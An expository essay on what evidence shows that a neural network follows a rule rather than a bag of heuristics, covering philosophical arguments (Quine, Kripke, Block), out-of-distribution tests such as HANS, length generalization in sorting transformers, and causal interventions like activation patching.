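# What Evidence Shows That a Neural Network Follows a Rule Rather Than Heuristics

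## What it means for a network to follow a rule

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small steps of arithmetic. Engineers prepare it for a task by running a training procedure, which gives the network examples with their right answers (the training data) and adjusts its internal numbers (its weights) to bring its answers closer to the right ones. The trained network often answers correctly, sometimes on inputs that were not in the training data. But because the engineers did not write the steps for the task themselves, they have no written account of how the network reaches its answers.

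A network that gives correct answers might produce them in several ways. It could carry out a rule, or algorithm, which is a single procedure that gives the right answer for every input in a stated range. It could use a lookup table, which stores input-answer pairs with no procedure behind them. Or it could combine a great many heuristics, cues that often point to the right answer without fully computing it (a "bag of heuristics"). A user who sees only correct answers cannot tell which method the network is using. The difference shows up when an input is unlike the training data.

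### A network small enough to read

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) works through a network that a reader can check by hand. The network's task comes from psychology, where researchers have given versions of it to infants and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of items and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation, which can be either "same" or "different". The answer is yes for a pair of diamonds and a pair of smiling faces, and also for two pairs that each contain two different items.

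Each item is coded as 0 or 1, so the network has four inputs, which feed into a layer of four units. The first unit multiplies the first input by 1 and the second by −1, adds the results, and replaces a negative sum with zero. The multipliers are called weights, and the resulting number is the unit's activation. The second unit does the same with the two weights swapped. Both activations are 0 if the first two items are the same, and one of them is 1 if the items differ. The other two units compare the second pair in the same way. A further layer and a single output unit combine these activations into a number that is zero when the two pairs have the same relation and above zero when they don't. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of parts like these.

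We can also describe the small network without multiplication, as an algorithm that checks whether the first pair match, whether the second pair match, and whether those two results agree. Whether the network actually carries out these steps is a separate question from whether its output is right.

### Functions and algorithms

Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who studied vision, gave the distinction its standard form by asking three questions about a supermarket cash register. The first is what the register computes and why. It computes addition, a function that maps pairs of numbers to single numbers. Addition is the right function because shoppers expect that buying nothing will cost nothing and that the order of the goods won't change the bill. The second question is how the register represents numbers and what algorithm it applies to them. It might use Arabic numerals and the school method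 of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when a column exceeds 9. The third is what physical parts carry out the algorithm. A child with a pencil may be running the same algorithm as the register's wires and transistors.

These levels constrain each other only loosely. Several algorithms can compute the same function, so knowing that a device adds does not tell us how it adds. But Marr also observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. He had used this to choose between two algorithms that he and Tomaso Poggio had proposed, one after the other, for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. Both computed the same function, and experiments on human perception were the main evidence against the first and for the second.

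### Three ways to add two-digit numbers

The whole numbers from 0 to 99 form 10,000 ordered pairs, and at least three quite different devices can add every pair correctly.

A lookup table stores all 10,000 sums, while the carrying procedure stores only the 100 sums of single digits and the instruction to work from right to left and carry.

The third device combines cues. It has a list of candidate answers from 0 to 198, and each cue gives one point to certain candidates. For the size cues, each number is sorted into a band of five, such as 35 to 39 or 45 to 49. Each pair of bands has a cue that gives a point to every candidate in the range where the sum must lie. The other cues depend only on the last digits of the two numbers. For 37 + 48, the size cue gives a point to every candidate from 80 to 88, and the last-digit cue gives a point to every candidate that ends in 5, so only 85 gets both.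 This always works because the size cue picks out nine consecutive numbers, which all end in different digits. There are 400 size cues, one for each ordered pair of the 20 bands, and 100 last-digit cues, one for each ordered pair of digits.

Now suppose that each device gets the input 137 + 248, and that the top band has no upper limit, so it includes every number from 95 upwards.

| Device | What it holds | 37 + 48 | 137 + 248 |
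|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 10,000 stored sums | 85 | no entry |
| Carrying procedure | 100 single-digit sums and the instruction to carry | 85 | 385 |
| Combined cues | 400 size cues and 100 last-digit cues | 85 | 195 |

The cues get the last digit right but the size badly wrong, as one would expect from a device that works out the two separately. To cover numbers up to 999, the table needs a million entries and the cue method needs 40,000 size cues, while the carrying procedure needs nothing new. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes the same comparison for multiplication. The school method uses 100 single-digit products and roughly 100 bits of instructions to produce every entry in a 10,000-entry table, so 9,900 of those entries are redundant. The method also gives answers for numbers beyond the table.

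But no amount of testing on two-digit pairs will distinguish the three. Philosophers raised this problem long before it came up for trained networks.

### Fitting a rule and being guided by one

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, W. V. Quine (1970) imagined two grammars of English that count the same infinite set of sentences as well formed. One school in Denmark teaches English by the first grammar and another by the second, and the boys from both end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who were taught it. For Quine, a rule fits behavior if it describes the behavior truly, and guides behavior if it helps cause it. The law of falling bodies, for example, fits the motion of a falling stone without guiding it.

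Quine set the bar for guidance high: the speaker has to know the rule and be able to state it. His target was the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that native speakers follow one particular grammar without being able to say what it is. Quine did not call this impossible. He asked what could count as evidence for it. Suppose that one grammar divides the string ABC into AB and C, the other divides it into A and BC, and the two never disagree about which strings are English. Asking the speakers which division is the real one gets nowhere, since the investigator doesn't yet know what the question means. The evidence would have to come from something beyond verdicts on sentences, and Quine suggested looking at which transformations or inferences a speaker will accept. (The argument is still in dispute. King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered it, and disagrees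 with that consensus.)

A trained network falls in the middle ground that bothered Quine. The small network above can't state anything, yet it seems reasonable to ask whether it compares the pairs one at a time. Unlike Quine's linguist, an investigator can look inside the system being studied. If a network adds by carrying, it should contain some state that depends on whether the last column overflowed, and changing that state should change the next digit of the answer. The lookup table and the 500 cues contain no such state. An experimenter can therefore look for guidance, in the sense of cause and effect, even in a system that can't report its own rules.

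### Quus

Quine's two grammars agree in every case, but the rules in Saul Kripke's 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* agree only in the cases examined so far. Verheggen describes the central example in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*. Suppose a person who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 is now given 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic asks why the answer shouldn't be 5, since the person may always have used "+" to mean "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All the person's earlier sums fit quus as well as they fit plus.

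Kripke's sceptic asks for more than evidence that a person meant plus. He wants a fact about the person that makes it true and that also justifies the answer 125. The argument concludes that there is no such fact, though Kripke did not endorse this conclusion in his own name. We can leave that question about meaning to philosophers of language, but the underlying problem applies to every trained network, because training data are finite and infinitely many functions fit any finite set of sums. The alternatives to addition are not always as contrived as quus. The 500 cues compute a function of the same type, which matches ordinary addition up to 99 and differs from it above that.

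Two of the replies that Verheggen describes carry over to networks, with mixed success. The philosopher Henry Jackman defends the naive answer that the person would have said 125 if asked. This is easy to check with a network by entering 68 + 57. An answer of 125 rules out Kripke's quus, but not the variants that differ from addition only on untested sums. James Shaw answers that addition is the most regular way to continue the sums already done. This seems a sensible guide to guessing, but training won't necessarily produce what a mathematician considers regular, and the 500 cues are again a difficult case.

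One of Kripke's objections to the naive answer is that people are disposed to get some sums wrong, and a disposition by itself doesn't mark which answers are errors. Geiger and colleagues meet the same difficulty in networks. A network might match their same-or-different algorithm on all inputs but one. By a strict standard, it implements a different algorithm, one that includes the exception. They suggest that the simpler algorithm might still explain more, for instance because ascribing simple algorithms tends to give better predictions, but they leave the choice between the two partly open. The network's answers alone seem unable to settle it.

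### Block's conversing table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends in part on the processing behind it, so how a system produces its answers would matter even if they were right for every possible input. He imagines a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. The number of conversations two people could type in that time is enormous but finite, and a very large team of programmers records all those in which one party's contributions are sensible. When a human types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random, and prints the next line. When the human replies, it narrows the search to conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine's half of the conversation is sensible whatever the human types, but Block says it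 "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

Two of the objections Block considers apply to networks. The first is that the machine could never exist, since by his rough count there are 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. The objection matters more for actual networks, whose storage is limited. There are about 10^20 pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, far more than any network has weights, so a network that reliably adds random ten-digit numbers can't be reading the sums off a table. This argument rules out only tables, because cues that each cover many inputs take up much less room.

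The other objection is that the machine fails once the conversation outlasts the recordings, whereas a person could in principle continue for ever. Block answers that people also stop, because they die and their memories may fill up. He agrees that a person with unlimited memory and no distractions would go on indefinitely, but points out that this is already a claim about the person's internal mechanisms. Similarly, every real network that does arithmetic has a maximum input length, so calling it a general adder means claiming that its procedure would still work if it had more room. That claim about the procedure goes beyond what a list of correct sums records.

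### Where heuristics end and rules begin

In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) study questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger, and they favour a bag-of-heuristics account of how several language models answer. Their definition of a heuristic is strict enough to test. It is a simple cue that helps to predict the model's answer without fully implementing the correct comparison rule. Formally, if g is the correct rule and f is a rule based on some cue, then f is a heuristic when f and g disagree on at least one pair of quantities. "The larger numeral wins" is a heuristic because it picks 110 cm, although 1.2 m is larger. A bag of heuristics is a weighted sum in which each cue contributes its value times a weight, and the total gives the model's preference.

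The definition is relative to a range of inputs. None of the 500 adding cues matches addition by itself. Together they match it on every two-digit pair, so the combination is not a heuristic on that range, but it becomes one when three-digit numbers are included. The definition also depends only on answers. It concerns what Quine called fitting, so a complete lookup table would satisfy it as easily as a proper procedure.

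Two heuristics can add up to the exact rule. For example, one heuristic for comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m is to compare the numerals, and another is to compare the units. In base-10 logarithms, the numerals differ by about 1.96 in favour of 110 cm, and the units differ by 2 in favour of 1.2 m. Adding the two differences with equal weights leaves 1.2 m ahead by about 0.04, which is the correct answer. This sum is correct for every pair of quantities, because multiplying a numeral by its unit amounts to adding their logarithms.

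The result changes if the cues are coarser and record only which side has the larger numeral or unit. Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m and comparing 130 cm with 1.2 m then produce the same cues, because in both cases the numeral favours the left and the unit favours the right. The correct answers are opposite, so no choice of weights can get both right. Whether a collection of cues amounts to the rule thus depends on how much information each cue preserves and how the cues combine, and hardly at all on how simple they are. Sasaki and colleagues say that their weighted-sum account does not identify a unique mechanism inside the model.

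Logic gates illustrate the same point more generally. A gate takes one or two bits and returns one bit, for example a 1 when both inputs are 1. Yet five gates can add a column of binary digits with its carry, a row of such columns can add whole numbers, and enough gates can implement any algorithm for inputs of a fixed size. Being made of simple parts therefore doesn't make a system a bag of heuristics, since every computer is made of simple parts.

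The 2024 forum post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* defines a heuristic as a local, simple, interpretable function that the network learned from its training data, such as a logical operation, a bit of arithmetic or a table lookup. For example, a unit might respond to dog ears together with a dog's snout by raising the score for "dog". The post proposes that such functions, feeding into one another from layer to layer, are a good model of everything a network does, with perhaps a thousand to a million of them active on a single input. It acknowledges that the hypothesis's main weakness is that it fits every possible finding, because basically anything can be broken down into enough heuristics. The post instead offers to test the narrower claim that people will be able to understand the individual heuristics.

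In this broad sense, a network can be "all heuristics" and still follow a rule. The post comes close to accepting this when it says that search or planning might run on heuristics. Under Sasaki and colleagues' narrower definition, the two claims can conflict, but only for a particular rule and a particular range.

Carrying differs from the 500 cues in how its parts are arranged. The carrying procedure applies the same step to every column and passes a single result, the carry, from each column to the next. The cues pass nothing to one another and are combined only in the final count. The two might also differ in how briefly they can be stated. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) considers the view that a neural network is itself an algorithm, with each multiplication as a step, and finds it coherent but at odds with what mathematicians mean by "algorithm". It proposes asking whether a program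 has a succinct algorithm. The test uses a function f, fixed in advance, that grows more slowly than its input, such as the square root. A program passes if it implements some algorithm whose size is at most f of the program's own size. With the square root, a program of a million symbols would need an algorithm of a thousand symbols or fewer.

Having a short description doesn't quite distinguish a rule from heuristics either. The 500 cues can be described in a few sentences, as above, and for two-digit numbers they could fairly be called a rule, though an odd one that schools don't teach. A network's own cues would probably be less orderly. But asking whether a network follows a rule is too vague unless we specify which rule and over what range of inputs.

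### Three claims of rising strength

Someone who says that a network has learned to add could mean any of three things.

The modest claim is that the network's answers match the rule on the inputs tested. Counting the errors is enough to check this, and if the inputs were chosen at random, the results are also evidence about untested inputs in the same range. If a network got 1 per cent of the 10,000 two-digit pairs wrong, the chance of it passing 1,000 random tests without an error would be below one in ten thousand. But the same number of tests would miss a single wrong pair nine times out of ten.

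A stronger claim is that the network matches the rule for every input in a stated range. For two-digit numbers, we can verify this by testing all 10,000 pairs. There are too many pairs of ten-digit numbers to test, so support for the claim has to come from a proof about the network's weights or an inference from how it computes.

The strongest claim is that the network computes by the rule, meaning that its internal states, and their effects on one another, match the steps of the procedure. This relation is usually called implementation. Whether it holds depends on what counts as a match. Philosophers have given "triviality arguments" that, on a loose enough standard, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. On a reasonable standard, the lookup table and the 500 cues do not compute by carrying, even though they match addition perfectly over two-digit numbers. If we know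 that a network does carry, column by column, we have a reason to expect it to answer 137 + 248 with 385 before we test it.

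## Evidence from behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

The lookup table, the carrying procedure and the 500 cues give the same answer to 37 + 48 but not to 137 + 248. The simplest way to find out what a network has learned is to test it on inputs like the second, where the rule and a particular heuristic predict different answers.

These inputs usually differ systematically from the training data (researchers call them "out-of-distribution"), because training tends to weed out any heuristic that often fails on the training data. But an unfamiliar input doesn't always distinguish a rule from heuristics. The sum 3 + 100 also lies outside the two-digit range, yet the cues get it right. The size cue allows the numbers from 95 to 103, the last-digit cue allows those ending in 3, and only 103 fits both. A network that gets this sum right could be following the carrying rule or combining cues.

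### Sentences that share their words

A well-known early test of this kind used natural language inference, a task in which a network reads two sentences and judges whether the first implies the second. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A network could get this right by understanding the grammar, or by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its own words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, called this assumption the lexical overlap heuristic. In MNLI, a standard training dataset, they found 2,158 examples that supported it and 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of the 261, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a network could handle them with one more heuristic about negation.

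McCoy and colleagues then built a test set called HANS around cases where the heuristic fails. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors", although both sentences use the same words. HANS also covers two narrower heuristics. Under the first, a sentence implies any unbroken stretch of its words, so "The senator near the lawyer danced" would wrongly imply "The lawyer danced". Under the second, a sentence implies any complete grammatical unit inside it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would wrongly imply "The artist slept". For each heuristic, the researchers wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 examples from each template.

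The four networks tested included BERT, which was then among the best language models. All four scored well on ordinary MNLI questions, and almost always answered correctly on HANS when the heuristics gave the right answer. When the heuristics gave the wrong answer, accuracy was below 10 per cent in most cases, whereas guessing would have scored 50 per cent. A network that simply could not handle the unfamiliar sentences might have scored about half, so a score near zero is much better evidence for the heuristics than a score near 50 per cent would have been. The heuristics did not account for all of BERT's answers, though. It got 39 per cent right when the sentence had joined subjects ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not imply "The actor saw the doctor") and none right when subject and object swapped places.

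A result of this kind holds for the particular network tested. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT 100 times on the same data. Every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on familiar questions, but accuracy on the subject-object swap ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. *UNMASK* (2026) reported average accuracy of about 10 per cent on the misleading overlap sentences for BERT with standard training. Training that discouraged detected shortcuts raised the average to about 54 per cent, which is close to guessing, and results differed widely between runs. Weakening a heuristic therefore does not by itself make a network follow the rule.

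### What a pass or a failure is worth

We can use invented numbers to illustrate how far a test result should change our opinion. Suppose we have 1,000 networks, half of which follow the rule and half of which use heuristics, and we can't tell them apart. A network that follows the rule passes our test with probability 0.8, and one that uses heuristics passes with probability 0.05. Then 400 networks that follow the rule and 25 that use heuristics pass, so a network that passes follows the rule with probability 400/425, or about 94 per cent. Of the 575 that fail, 100 follow the rule, or about 17 per cent.

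Both figures depend on the choice of test.

| Test | Passes with the rule | Passes with heuristics | Chance of the rule after a pass | Chance of the rule after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and heuristics predict different answers | 0.8 | 0.05 | 94% | 17% |
| Heuristics usually give the right answer too | 0.8 | 0.75 | 52% | 44% |
| Something else stops the rule from working | 0.1 | 0.05 | 67% | 49% |

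Whether a network passes or fails a test on unfamiliar inputs is weak evidence if heuristics would usually pass too. If the unfamiliar format would make even a network that has the rule fail, then even a dramatic failure barely changes the odds that the network has the rule.

The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one network in ten had the rule, a pass on the well-chosen test would raise its probability to 64 per cent rather than 94. Adding more questions of the same type may not help much, because a network that gets one swapped subject and object wrong will probably get the next thousand wrong. It is usually better to add a test that some other heuristic would fail.

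### Sorting longer lists

Experimenters often make inputs unfamiliar by changing their length. They train a network on short inputs and test it on longer ones, and success is called length generalization. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) ran this test on small transformers that they could also examine from the inside. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models, and their attention layers let the calculation at one position in a sequence use information from other positions. These transformers had two attention layers, although one is enough for sorting, and they learned to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers with no measured errors.

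The researchers then switched off the second attention layer. Some networks still sorted perfectly, which showed that they needed only the first layer ("single-stage"). The accuracy of the others dropped to almost zero, which showed that they needed both ("two-stage"). The single-stage networks failed on lists longer than 16, while the two-stage networks sorted them almost perfectly. Switching off the layer thus predicted a difference between the networks that could not be seen from their accuracy on familiar lists.

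Both types of network had the same training data, and their random starting weights determined which type they became. When both layers started at the same scale, 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. All 100 did when the second layer's scale was raised from 0.010 to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's scale was raised to 0.012 instead.

The single-stage networks fail because of crowding, and the details don't support the conclusion that they have heuristics while the two-stage networks have the rule. To sort a list, a network has to find the next larger number repeatedly, which is harder when several candidates are close together. For K numbers chosen at random from 1 to N, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is (N + 1)/(K + 1). With N = 256, that is about 15 for a list of 16 numbers but only 2 for a list of 128. Crowding also causes errors at familiar lengths. Single-stage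 networks trained on lists of 32 placed only 89 per cent of the numbers correctly when the list was a shuffled run of 32 consecutive integers. Random sampling would produce such a list about once in 10^39 attempts, so ordinary testing would almost certainly have missed the problem.

The two-stage networks sorted those runs perfectly, but every network failed abruptly once the gap between two neighbouring values became large enough. The two-stage networks could usually handle larger gaps than the others. Longer lists drawn from the same range have smaller gaps, so tests on longer lists tend not to expose this failure. A network can therefore sort lists many times longer than any in its training and still fail on some short ones.

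The pattern also changed with the task and the design. For finding the smallest number in a list, the single-stage networks did better on long lists. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each attention layer two parallel units instead of one, all the resulting sorting networks were single-stage and handled longer lists. Success on longer lists is evidence that a network can handle whatever becomes more common as lists grow. Whether the network has learned a general sorting procedure depends on whether it could fail in other ways.

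### Training data that reward a shortcut

A network that fails might be of a type that can't learn the rule, or it might have learned something else. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. Their task uses graphs, which are sets of points (nodes) with lines (edges) joining some of them. For every pair of nodes, the network has to predict whether a path connects them. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes, in which each possible edge was present with probability 0.08. The networks got almost every new random graph completely right. They got almost none completely right when the graphs were made of two separate chains of ten nodes, or of two separate groups of ten in which every node was joined to all the others in its group.

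This task has an exact algorithm. Write the graph as a table A, with a 1 for each pair of nodes that share an edge and for each node paired with itself, and a 0 elsewhere. The entries of the power A^k count the walks of k steps between two nodes. If an entry is still zero at a high enough power, no path exists. Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can carry out this algorithm for paths of up to 3^L steps, because each layer can triple the distance covered. They also proved that no such network without negative weights can handle every graph with longer paths. In experiments, ordinary two-layer transformers showed the same limit of nine steps. The longest path in a ten-node chain is nine steps, so the networks that failed had enough layers.

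They had instead learned a heuristic that counts edges. In a random graph, two nodes with many edges are probably connected. In the two tightly joined groups, every node has nine edges, so the heuristic wrongly predicts that nodes in different groups are connected. The random training graphs sometimes contained connected nodes more than nine steps apart, which the exact algorithm can't handle in two layers but edge-counting can often guess, so training rewarded edge-counting. When the researchers removed the graphs with distances above nine and trained the same type of network on the rest, it handled the two chains and did better on the two groups. The original failure therefore came from what those networks had learned rather than from a limit of their design. However, networks trained only on distances well within their reach failed on longer chains.

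*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar choice in a copying task. A special trigger symbol appears twice in a sequence, and after the second appearance the network must output the symbol that followed the first. The general method, called an induction head, is to find the earlier trigger and copy the next symbol. But in the training sequences, the filler before the first trigger was always as long as the filler between the answer and the second trigger. With three filler symbols in each stretch, the triggers are at positions 4 and 9 and the answer is at position 5. A network can therefore succeed by copying from position 5 when it reaches position 9, ignoring the trigger. Moving the first trigger to position 2 separates the two methods, because the answer moves to position 3 while the shortcut still copies from position 5.

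Which method the network learns depends on how varied the training sequences are. If the filler is always three symbols long, every example strengthens the same link between positions. If its length varies, the examples strengthen many different links a little, but every example strengthens the induction head. Kawata and colleagues measured this variation by dividing the probability of each length by the length and taking the largest result as a share of the total. The share is 1 when the length is always three, and about 0.27 when all lengths from three to eight are equally likely. For a simplified one-layer transformer and a simplified training procedure, they proved that the network learns the general method when the share is low enough and fails on some unequal stretches when the share is too high. The threshold falls as the number of possible triggers grows. Three-layer transformers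 with ordinary training shifted in the same direction, though less sharply.

This study also shows how to get more out of a failure. The shortcut predicts a specific wrong answer, the symbol at the halfway position, and the researchers counted how often the networks gave it. Returning to the invented numbers, suppose that 90 per cent of the failures by networks with heuristics take exactly the predicted form, but only 5 per cent of the failures by networks with the rule do. A failure of that form would then leave the rule with a probability of about 1 per cent, instead of 17. The near-zero scores on HANS are persuasive for the same reason. (Training data can leave a network's goal ambiguous in a similar way, a problem known as goal misgeneralization.)

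### Two-digit sums in a wider layout

Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained very small transformers on all 10,000 two-digit sums, the same set that the three adding devices cover.

Shintani argues that holding back a random fifth of the sums for testing, as many experimenters would have done, would show little. Adding a column means combining two digits and a possible carry, so there are only 200 different column steps, and the remaining sums would contain all of them. A network that used the 500 cues would also pass, because each cue covers at least 25 sums and the remaining sums would almost certainly include examples of every cue. Random hold-outs can expose a lookup table, but they can't distinguish carrying from use of the cues.

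Shintani wrote the sums with leading zeros, as in 49+07=056, and the network got 92 per cent right, averaged over five training runs. When the same sums appeared in a three-digit layout, as in 049+007=0056, it got 0.08 per cent right. The network used a separate learned code for each position in the string, and the wider layout moved the digits to different positions. A network that carried correctly could also fail in this way, so the drop is weak evidence about whether the network had learned to carry.

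Adding the wider layout to the training data raised accuracy on that layout to 44 per cent, but accuracy on genuine three-digit sums stayed at zero. The failure on three-digit sums is more informative. When two-digit numbers are added, the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1, depending on whether the tens column overflows. A network can therefore treat that digit as a carry flag, and no two-digit sum will contradict it, much as no sum below 57 contradicts quus. The networks' preferences fitted this account, strongly favouring the flag over the true digit at the hundreds position. Extra training examples aimed at the confusion reversed the preference, while the same amount of extra training on familiar sums did not.

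Even then, the networks got fewer than 5 per cent of the three-digit sums right, because they often produced the correct upper digits and attached the wrong lower ones. Training them to match the lower digits to the correct upper digits raised accuracy to between 54 and 70 per cent, depending on the type of sum. In a larger version, most of the remaining errors were in the tens digit, and training on examples aimed at those errors raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66 to 82 per cent. A single score for three-digit addition would not have separated these problems. But each repair changed the networks through further training, so the later errors don't show exactly what the original networks would have done if the layout had not interfered.

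### Whether one error refutes the rule

Wei (2026) takes a much stricter view of errors in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, arguing that if a rule has no exceptions, any accuracy below 100 per cent proves that the network has not learned it at all. Wei points out that a child who understands addition does not occasionally answer 5 to 2 + 2. In the illustration, this means setting the pass rate under the rule to 1, so a single failure reduces the probability of the rule to zero.

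Wei is right if "learning the rule" means giving the correct answer for every input in the range, since one wrong answer is then enough to show that the network hasn't learned it. But a wrong answer doesn't show that the network computes by some other method. A network that carries properly but slips in one column out of every thousand would get about 98 per cent of 16-digit sums right but only 37 per cent of 1,000-digit sums. It would be a mistake to call its method a statistical pattern that merely correlates with addition. Wei's own paper describes how small errors build up over a long calculation, which is one way that a network using the right method can give a wrong answer.

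Linguists and psychologists use Chomsky's distinction between competence, the knowledge a system has, and performance, what it does when asked to use that knowledge. Most English speakers lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses because they run out of working memory, not because they lack the grammar. The psychologist Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply the same distinction to machines. He gives the example of infants, who drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity. In a test that needs no motor skill, however, infants stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, apparently because they expected it to fall.

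Several things may have limited performance in the experiments above. One is number format, as in Shintani's wider layout. Another is position encoding. Gatmiry and colleagues left position codes out of their sorting networks because a network can't use a code for a position that did not appear in training. A third is working space. A two-layer network that finds paths by multiplying tables is using a sound method, but it runs out of layers after nine steps.

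A determined defender could explain away any failure in this way, so the defender should name the constraint and predict what will happen when an experimenter removes it. Firestone describes a case where such a prediction failed. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that Nim lacked the knowledge itself. Similarly, Shintani's networks still failed at three-digit addition after they had practised the wider layout.

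Success is also hard to interpret under Wei's standard, because a sample of correct answers can miss a rare error. Wei trained a network on sequences of 16 binary digits to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, and reports 100 per cent accuracy at lengths of up to a million. The test used ten sequences of length 100,000 and one of length 1,000,000. A network that failed on one sequence in five would still get ten in a row right about 11 per cent of the time.

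The design of Wei's network is a better reason to trust it. The network applies the same small local rule at every position and rounds the result to an exact symbol after each step, so there are few distinct situations in which it could go wrong. Wei also trained it on the correct next step at each position, so the training data supplied the procedure. The experiment shows that a network can store a rule and apply it for a very long time, but it is weaker evidence that networks learn such rules from questions and answers alone.

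### When few inputs are unfamiliar

All of these tests depend on knowing what the network has already seen. That is easy with 10,000 sums but very hard with a large language model, whose training text may contain trillions of words and word fragments. A question that looks new to the tester may closely resemble examples in that text. The network could then pass by using heuristics that happen to cover the question, and the test would be closer to the second row of the table, where a pass gives almost no evidence that the network follows a rule.

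In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that people think with symbols and rules, because anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". The neural networks of the time did not guarantee this ability, and BERT's failures on swapped subjects and objects fit that criticism well. But Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that large language models now combine familiar ideas in new ways, learn new tasks from a few examples, and produce sentences with new structures. About 67 per cent of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a fairly early model, had a grammatical structure that matched no sentence in the training data.

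Griffiths and colleagues conclude that such behaviour no longer proves that a mind works by manipulating symbols, because networks with no built-in symbols produce it too. They accept that the networks may have learned to implement a symbolic system during training, in which case the old inference would still be sound. The behaviour alone doesn't settle whether they did, and neither do the remaining failures. Misspellings and changes of capitalization can still alter a language model's response to a dangerous request, which suggests that the model relies on piecemeal cues. But people also let their knowledge of the world distort their judgements of logic, and Griffiths and colleagues suggest that some failures on long inputs may reflect memory limits like those of human listeners.

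They recommend testing people and networks under comparable conditions, on tasks that differ enough from the training text, and recording the pattern of errors as well as the score. They also call for experiments that change a network's internal states and measure the effect on its answers.

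## Evidence from interventions inside the network

An investigator who can read a network's activations might start by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact about the input from those activations. A probe trained on the adding device with 500 cues can predict every time whether the last column overflows and leaves a 1 to carry, even though the device doesn't carry. Of the device's 100 last-digit cues, 45 are for digits that add up to 10 or more, and the probe only has to check whether the active cue is one of them. The device holds this information but doesn't use it to set the tens digit.

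Probes on real networks have the same weakness. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2025) that a successful probe does not guarantee that the activations play any part in producing the answer. Geiger and colleagues, whose hand-built network compares two pairs of items, say that an internal state represents something only if it carries the information, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can be wrong. To learn whether a system uses a state, an investigator has to change the state and see what happens to the answer.

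In the earlier example, 37 + 48, we can replace the activations of the last-digit cues with those from 31 + 42, which has no carry. If these activations supplied a carry as well as a last digit, the answer would fall to 73. The device answers 83, because the size cue still limits the answer to the numbers from 80 to 88.

### Swapping one variable between two inputs

Researchers call this replacement an interchange intervention, or activation patching. They run the network on a "base" input and a "source" input, copy some activations from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish its calculation. They also need an algorithm that predicts the answer the network should give after the replacement.

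The algorithm for judging whether two pairs show the same relation can be drawn as three gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. The first two gates each check one pair, and the third compares their results to give the answer.

In the base input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no. In the source input 0, 1, 1, 1, only the second pair matches, so the answer is also no. If we copy the source's result for the second pair into the base, the last gate receives "match" from both sides and the answer becomes yes. This is a demanding prediction because neither input has that answer. The network would still answer no if the copied activations had no effect or carried only the source's final answer.

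In the hand-built network, the four units of the first layer have activations 0, 0, 0, 1 on the base input and 0, 1, 0, 0 on the source. The last two units belong to the second pair. Copying their activations from the source to the base gives 0, 0, 0, 0, which makes the output zero. Zero means yes, so the network passes the test.

A single swap proves little, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. With four items coded as 0 or 1, there are 16 inputs and so 256 combinations of base and source for each variable. Swapping activations that had no effect would still score 50 per cent, because the base and the source agree about the second pair half the time. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues check a larger hand-built network whose items can be any of three shapes. The network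 and the algorithm agree on all 81 inputs, all 6,561 swaps for each variable, and all 531,441 double swaps, which take the two variables from two different sources.

### When an algorithm is an abstraction of a network

These swaps test for a formal relation called causal abstraction. It requires an alignment map, which assigns some of the network's activations to each variable of the algorithm and maps their values to values of that variable. In the hand-built network, for example, the two units for the second pair count as "match" when their activations are equal.

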